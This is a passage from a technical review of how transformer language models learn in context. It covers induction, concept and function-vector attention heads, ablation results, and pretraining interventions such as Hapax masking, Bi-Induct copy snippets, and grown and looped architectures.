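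The tasks also differed in a way that favors different heads. Crosbie and Shutova used only classification tasks, with a handful of labels that appeared in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt used 45 tasks across scoring and testing. In the 32 they classed as abstractive, the model usually can't copy the answer. In most of the extractive tasks, the answer isn't an earlier example's label either.

Crosbie and Shutova's results support the explanation based on tasks, since Llama-3-8B lost much more accuracy on movie reviews when it had to take an arbitrary label from the examples. Gao and Gao's circuit for "foo" and "bar" labels also supports it, because later heads in the circuit find and copy the label that fits the query. A direct test would repeat the arbitrary-label tasks but leave the top function-vector heads intact. If accuracy still fell sharply, the likely reason would be that the model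 could no longer copy labels. If it hardly fell, the overlap between head types would explain most of Crosbie and Shutova's result.

### Separate heads for tokens and meanings

Random tokens can only reveal heads that copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names. A model might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", for example. They took a head's output from just before the second appearance of "waxwing" and inserted it into another prompt, where the word had not appeared before, at the position just before a final "w". If this raised the probability of the second piece, "ax", the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called these heads concept induction heads. They tend to attend to the last piece of a word, while token induction heads attend to the next piece to copy.

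Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head does by giving models a list of ten words and the beginning of a second list to continue. The second list could repeat the first list's words or contain their translations, synonyms or opposites. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Second list | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same random tokens | Copying fails | Little effect |
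| The same English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translations, synonyms or opposites | Little effect | Accuracy drops |

The model could still copy English words after either removal because it had another way to copy them. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8B, with the same number removed, rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form with the same meaning. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Token heads may also help translate words that have only one token.

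Another experiment separated the roles of concept heads and function-vector heads. The researchers recorded the output of Llama-2-7B's concept heads as the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted that output into a prompt that asked for a translation from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Inserting the output of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. So when this model translates, concept heads supply the word to translate and function-vector heads supply the task.

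This limits what we can conclude about copying from Yin and Steinhardt's result. They scored heads on random tokens, so the ones they removed were token induction heads. Their finding that larger models hardly need these heads for few-shot tasks doesn't rule out copying at the level of meanings. Concept heads and function-vector heads overlap, though. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues studied, the same head scored highest in both categories.

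### Sequences where induction heads are necessary

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* that models needed induction heads to predict random tokens that repeat in more than one order. Suppose a prompt mixes the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Within a chunk, c is followed by a if b came before it, and by b if c is the first token. Looking up what followed c gives both a and b, so a head has to use the surrounding tokens to choose between them. The main experiment used eight tokens in four different orders, and a harder version also arranged the chunks into repeating groups.

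Three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family learned to predict these sequences from the context. When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost much of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads had a small or negligible effect.

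Over the course of the prompt, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the token that had followed the current one in the right kind of chunk. They depended on heads in earlier layers that gather information about the preceding tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed one such head, which attended to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the right context. A previous-token head in a large model can therefore pass on more than the identity of one token, because earlier layers have already added information from further back to that token's representation.

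The answer to each of these problems is a token from the prompt, so the result fits the task-based account. Saanum and colleagues note that their circuit may be unable to learn the abstract relationships that other few-shot problems require. They also removed every induction head at once, a more drastic intervention than Crosbie and Shutova's.

### Why small drops are hard to interpret

A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the removed heads were unimportant, because other heads may do the same job, as in Singh and colleagues' toy network. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, GPT-2 large lost the least of any model when the researchers removed its five strongest induction heads. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 443 connected heads, including many induction heads, eliminated 97 percent of the improvement on repeated random tokens. Redundancy is less of a concern for Yin and Steinhardt's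 result because they removed up to 20 percent of heads, and the token-loss difference did fall.

Heads in the same group can also have opposite effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models on tasks where a hidden rule assigns the label A or B to a pair of numbers. Among the heads that respond to the labels in few-shot examples, some, which Wang calls writers, supported the right answer, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In one case, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

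Wang's models were not good at these tasks. In that same case, the intact model was right only 54.6 percent of the time, and guessing would give about 50, so opposing heads may matter less when a model performs well. A head's role can also change with the task, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer when the task was to give opposites. Even so, the experiment shows that averaging over a group of heads can hide large effects in both directions.

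### The evidence on newer models

The published evidence doesn't cover the leading models of 2026. Researchers need access to a model's internal activations to disable its heads, and the companies behind the strongest models don't release the weights. The largest model Yin and Steinhardt tested has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports head ablations in newer Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but ranks heads by how they combine information during reasoning, not by their induction or function-vector scores.

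Kapl and colleagues made the most recent comparison of both head types, repeating Yin and Steinhardt's procedure on models they had trained themselves. They tested three versions of a 3-billion-parameter design. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew during training by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers. The third passed its input through the same eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

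The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model, both for few-shot tasks and for later tokens. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model were copies of two heads that had formed before the first duplication. Kapl and colleagues also trained small versions of these designs on the Omniglot task with fixed labels. The grown and looped networks kept more of their in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer network and memorized less. The balance between copying and other mechanisms therefore depends partly on a model's design, so results from one family of models may not hold for another. Each language model in the comparison came from a single training run.

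### Function-vector heads that began as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight saved versions of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve about when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, and kept improving throughout training.

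They offer two conjectured explanations. The model might learn induction first, as an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and replace it after learning something more effective. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, a function-vector head might combine induction with another mechanism, and its induction score might fall because its attention becomes more varied. In that case, function-vector heads that do little induction should matter less, yet removing them still harmed performance considerably.

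A falling induction score could also mean that a head has moved from copying tokens to copying meanings. Feucht and colleagues found that some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had been good at copying random tokens earlier in training, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

Yin and Steinhardt only speculate that induction helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. Saved versions of a model show which behavior came first, but not whether the later one depended on it. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads.

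## Experiments that change language-model pretraining

Disabling heads in a trained model shows which heads it relies on now, but not which ones it needed to learn. A model might need induction heads to learn few-shot tasks, then stop using them once other heads have taken over. Removing them at the end of training would then do little harm, even though the model could never have learned the tasks without them. Conversely, even if removing the heads does great harm, a model that never had them might still have learned the same tasks in another way.

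The scaffolding idea is plausible because Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Şahin and colleagues also cite a precedent from earlier research, in which models trained to fill in missing words suddenly developed attention patterns that follow sentence structure, and needed these patterns to learn grammar later. To find out whether induction heads play a similar role in few-shot learning, researchers have to change pretraining so that the heads form more weakly or more strongly, then test which abilities still develop. This takes far more computation than ablation. Şahin and colleagues' main models have 1 billion parameters, and each took 72 hours to train on eight high-end graphics processors.

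### Repetition controls how strongly induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small two-layer models on web text and varied the share of text chunks in which some pair of neighboring tokens occurred more than once. Induction heads became stronger as this share increased, and none formed when it was only 30 percent.

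The share had no clear effect on when the heads formed. That depended on how much text the model saw each time it updated its weights. With B sequences of C tokens per update, induction heads began to form after about

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

updates. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, and doubling the sequence length lowers it to about 1,800. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

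In the toy tasks, by contrast, a longer context delayed the induction head. This is probably because a toy sequence has only one answer to predict, so extra exemplars are just distractors, while longer text gives a language model more tokens to predict and more repetitions to learn from. When training is measured in tokens instead of updates, longer sequences also delay the heads in language models, but only by about 30 percent per doubling, much less than the fourfold delay the toy theory predicts.

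Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added a penalty to the loss for the heads' attention pattern, but the model learned to copy by reading from a neighboring position instead. They also tried resetting any head whose induction score passed 0.3 to random weights, but the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Training seems to produce copying as long as copying lowers the loss, so they changed the loss.

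### Taking away the reward for copying

The Hapax method is named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text unchanged but omits a token from the loss if that token has followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. Suppose each word and period in "The red kite circled. The red kite landed." is one token. The loss skips the second "red" and the second "kite", because "The red" and "red kite" have occurred before. It still counts "landed", where an induction head would wrongly favor "circled".

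The rule therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it, because among the tokens that still count in training, the right answer is never one that followed the current token earlier in the context. This penalty affects how the few-shot results should be interpreted.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model from the same starting weights, using the Pythia settings and 41.7 billion tokens. The Hapax loss skipped 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7 percent. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's.

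Training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain this drop. During training, a third model skipped the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied random tokens with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the Hapax model. The Hapax model apparently regained some ability to copy later in training, so the method weakened copying without eliminating it.

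The Hapax model did not show the sudden transition seen in the ordinary model, where 12 of the 128 attention heads rose sharply early in training to an induction score above 0.8. Only one head in the Hapax model passed that score, and it took about 1,800 steps. In repeat runs with two more random seeds, the ordinary model's token-loss difference climbed to 0.45 nats by step 1,600, while the Hapax model's stayed near zero and later became negative.

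They then recomputed the token-loss difference using only texts in which neither token 50 nor token 500 could be copied from an earlier pair. The ordinary model no longer showed a jump, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the sudden rise Olsson and colleagues used as a sign of in-context learning mostly reflects copying.

### A few-shot test that copying can't pass

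As expected, the Hapax model did worse on extractive tasks. It picked the first of three words with 19.1 percent accuracy, compared with 94.9 percent for the ordinary model. Abstractive tasks, where the model has to produce the answer, were the more important test, and the two models scored about the same on them. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 of these tasks with five examples per prompt, and the Hapax model averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model.

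Some tasks that are abstractive in principle have so few possible answers that the right one usually appears in the prompt anyway. Suppose a model has to label a movie review as positive or negative. The review is negative, and three of the five examples in the prompt are labeled "negative". A model that copies the label of a random example will be right 60 percent of the time, even if it can't judge reviews at all.

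The researchers therefore added a target-excluded test, in which no example has the same answer as the query. For the negative review, all five examples would be positive reviews labeled "positive", so repeating a label always gives the wrong answer. The table shows percent accuracy on both versions of the test for some tasks.

| Task | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, target excluded | Hapax, standard | Hapax, target excluded |
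|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 64.6 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 36.8 |
| Person to instrument | 23.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

The ordinary model's apparent skill at judging reviews disappeared. It scored 23.9 percent at naming the instrument a musician plays, about what random guessing among the four possible answers would give. On the target-excluded test, the two models differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the Hapax model was better on 26 of them. The ordinary model was better at capitalizing a whole word and answering common-sense questions.

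The count of 26 out of 28 probably overstates the Hapax model's advantage. Excluding the target from the examples removes the benefit of copying, but it also rewards a model for avoiding answers that have already appeared, which is what the Hapax loss trains for. The sentiment results show this avoidance clearly, because the Hapax model did much better when the right label was missing from the examples than when it was present. A model that was simply judging reviews should not show that gap. The gap was even wider in a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, where the Hapax model scored 28.8 percent on the standard test and 86.7 percent on the target-excluded one.

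Tasks in which answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, because excluding the target hardly changes the prompts. The Hapax model did better than the ordinary model on country capitals, past tenses, plurals and several translation tasks. Part of this lead may come from the ordinary model sometimes repeating an example's answer by mistake, but the Hapax model formed the right past tense 78 percent of the time, so it had clearly learned to do that task. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples.

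The Hapax model also learned these tasks no later than the ordinary model. In the runs with extra seeds, both models scored below 3 percent on the target-excluded test until step 3,000 and then improved together, even though the ordinary model had learned to copy much earlier. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. The Hapax result suggests that some of that early rise may have come from repeating labels.

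### The heads that remained, and a stricter mask

Some induction heads remained in the Hapax model, but most of them had stopped copying. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores, six made the correct token less likely on repeated random text, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

Previous-token heads help explain why the attention pattern survived. A model needs them for other purposes, such as joining words split into several tokens, and once they exist, a later head can pick up their output by chance. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training, so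 the random starting weights already favored them, as seems to have happened in Singh and colleagues' toy network.

The experiment therefore shows that models can learn abstractive tasks without strong token copying, but not that they can learn them without the induction circuit, because half of that circuit remained in the Hapax model. Heads that copy whole words or meanings also developed about as strongly in the Hapax model as in the ordinary one, and so did function-vector heads, which still mattered for few-shot accuracy. Copying meanings could be a necessary step in learning these tasks, and exact-match masking can't test that.

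A stricter version of the mask comes closer to testing it. Text contains many near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which a model stores as separate tokens with similar vectors. The stricter mask also excluded a token from the loss if it and the token before it both resembled those in an earlier pair. This removed 52.5 percent of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89 percent.

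Few-shot learning also got worse, with average accuracy on the standard test falling to 10.9 percent, about half that of the ordinary model. On the target-excluded test, the stricter model was better on 16 of the 26 tasks with significant differences, but its average was lower, at 12.8 percent compared with 15.1, because its gains were mostly small and some of its losses were large. Its accuracy rose from 0.6 to 6.9 percent on antonyms but fell from 63.9 to 23.9 percent on plurals. It matched the ordinary model on country capitals and did better on most of the translation tasks.

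Şahin and colleagues treat the stricter model as a stress test, because the mask also removed useful information unrelated to copying. That may well explain the weaker results, but they would look much the same if learning to copy similar words helped with other tasks. The random-masking control can't distinguish these explanations, since it skipped only 31.7 percent of tokens and stopped after 5,000 steps. A control that skipped 52.5 percent at random and trained to the end would show how much of the drop in performance came from having less to learn from.

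The tasks were simple, and nearly all asked for a single word. The models were still bad at many of them, and the Hapax model averaged only about 6 percent on translation. Results were similar at 2.8 billion parameters, where the Hapax model averaged 30.3 percent on the target-excluded test and the ordinary model averaged 18.4 percent. Both sizes are small by current standards. Tasks with several steps of reasoning, which models this small can't do, may depend more on having learned to copy first.

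### Adding copies to the training text

Even if strong induction heads aren't needed for abstractive tasks, extra training on copying might help a model learn from examples sooner or better. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with Bi-Induct, which mixes short artificial snippets into ordinary text. A forward snippet contains 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A backward snippet repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a balanced version of the method uses both kinds. At the start of training, each ordinary text had a 50% chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end.

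The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, all models trained for the same number of updates on sequences of the same length, so training with snippets took no more computation than training without them.

Sabry and Belz write that induction heads emerge "earlier" in models trained with snippets, meaning in lower layers. They examined only the final models, so they couldn't determine whether the heads formed sooner in training. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads started about three and two layers lower than in models trained only on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, clear induction heads started lowest in the natural-text model, around layers 10 and 11. That model also had more of them, with positive copying scores for 12 of the heads selected as the strongest in each layer, compared with six in the best model trained with snippets. The paper's claim that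 the snippets reliably increase induction-head activity therefore fits the smaller models better than the largest one.

Changes in the heads did not bring matching changes in few-shot scores. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best models trained with snippets averaged 22.5, 23.9 and 24.3 percent at the three sizes, and the natural-text models averaged 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2. These benchmarks may be too hard to distinguish such small models, since a nearly eightfold increase in size raised the natural-text average by only 1.5 points. On a second set of 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a letter or choosing a word from a list, the models were about equal at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

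The researchers also disabled the strongest induction heads in each layer and measured the change in the average score on the simpler tasks. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads | Natural text, random heads | Forward snippets, induction heads | Forward snippets, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
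| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model more at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets produced copying heads that the model didn't especially need, possibly because several of them did the same job. The measurements look noisy, though, particularly for the smallest model, where removing random heads improved the score by 17 percent.

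Some of the harm may also have come from losing the natural text that the snippets replaced. Models trained with forward snippets had a higher loss on ordinary text, by about 0.17 nats at the smallest size and 0.06 at the largest. Random tokens may also be poor training material, since web text already contains plenty of repetition and 20 random tokens don't resemble a few-shot prompt. Exact copies helped in the toy experiments of Bratulić and colleagues, but there the copies were part of the task.

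Even models that saw only backward snippets developed almost no heads for backward copying. Scores for backward copying never rose above about 0.04, while the strongest forward heads scored close to 1. Training on a pattern evidently doesn't guarantee a head for it. Forward copying may have an advantage because it helps predict natural text throughout training, whereas the backward snippets became rarer and finally disappeared.

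### Growing and looping, on characters and on text

Kapl and colleagues used both Omniglot classification and ordinary text to test their two designs, models that grow by duplicating layers and models that loop through the same layers. Their study is a rare direct test of whether results on a toy task predict results on language.

The Omniglot experiments used Chan and colleagues' format, with fixed labels and a matching exemplar in every sequence. They compared ordinary networks with four and 12 layers, a network that looped through four layers three times, and one that grew from four layers to eight and then 12. In all of them, in-context learning rose early and then faded as memorizing improved. After 40 million steps, the grown and looped networks had kept more in-context learning than the ordinary 12-layer network but were worse at recalling memorized labels.

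However, the ordinary four-layer network finished with about the same scores as the grown one. The grown network had reached 12 layers after only 100,000 steps, so it spent nearly all of its training at full depth, but it still behaved like the shallow network it started from. The advantage may therefore come from starting shallow rather than from reusing layers. The same doubt applies to a second test, in which the researchers assigned new labels in every sequence so that memorizing couldn't help. The grown, looped and four-layer networks all learned to use the context earlier than the 12-layer network, but by a million steps all four were almost always right.

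The memory test also doesn't detect the strategy that Singh and colleagues found in 2025, in which a model recalls a stored label only if that label is in the context. The looped network did especially badly on this test, but it may have memorized more than its score indicates.

The language models had up to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers trained all versions on the same text in the same order. The table compares the largest grown and looped models with an ordinary 36-layer model, and includes the Omniglot results for reference.

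| Measure | Grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot: in-context learning kept | More | More |
| Omniglot: recall of stored labels | Worse | Much worse |
| Improvement from early to late tokens | Larger | Larger |
| Average loss on long texts | Lower | Higher |
| Few-shot score on 19 language tasks | Higher | About the same |
| Math word problems, eight examples | About 7 points higher | Slightly higher |
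| General knowledge test (MMLU) | About the same | Slightly lower |

As predicted from the Omniglot result, both models gained more from additional context than the ordinary model did. But part of this difference arose because they were worse at predicting the first tokens of a text. The grown model caught up at around token 1,000 and was better after that, while the looped model stayed behind throughout. The looped model had fewer separate parameters, about 2.45 billion, which could explain its higher loss.

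The prediction was less successful for few-shot tasks. On Omniglot, the grown and looped networks kept about the same amount of in-context learning. On the 19 tasks, however, only the grown language model did clearly better than the ordinary one, and it trailed early in training. On math word problems, the grown and looped models both led the ordinary one even with no examples in the prompt, so some of their advantage doesn't come from learning from examples. The grown model's lead widened with more examples, which suggests that it used them better, but the looped model's lead had almost disappeared at eight examples.

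Unlike the grown Omniglot network, the grown language model used context without its memory getting weaker. It scored 39.3 percent on the knowledge test, and the ordinary model scored 39.2. In the toy task, a network can answer every training query by either copying or memorizing, so doing more of one reduces the need for the other. A language model needs both, because many words in a text can't be copied from earlier in it.

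A task between the two extremes gave more consistent results. Kapl and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on strings from artificial languages, each defined by rules about which symbol may follow which, and tested them on languages they had never seen. Both kinds of network predicted the allowed next symbols better than an ordinary network, starting about 15 symbols into the first string. This result held on average across four training runs of each kind, although the looped network used vectors twice as long. Like Omniglot, the task requires working out a new pattern from the current sequence, whereas most of the 19 few-shot language tasks require recognizing a familiar relation and recalling a stored answer.
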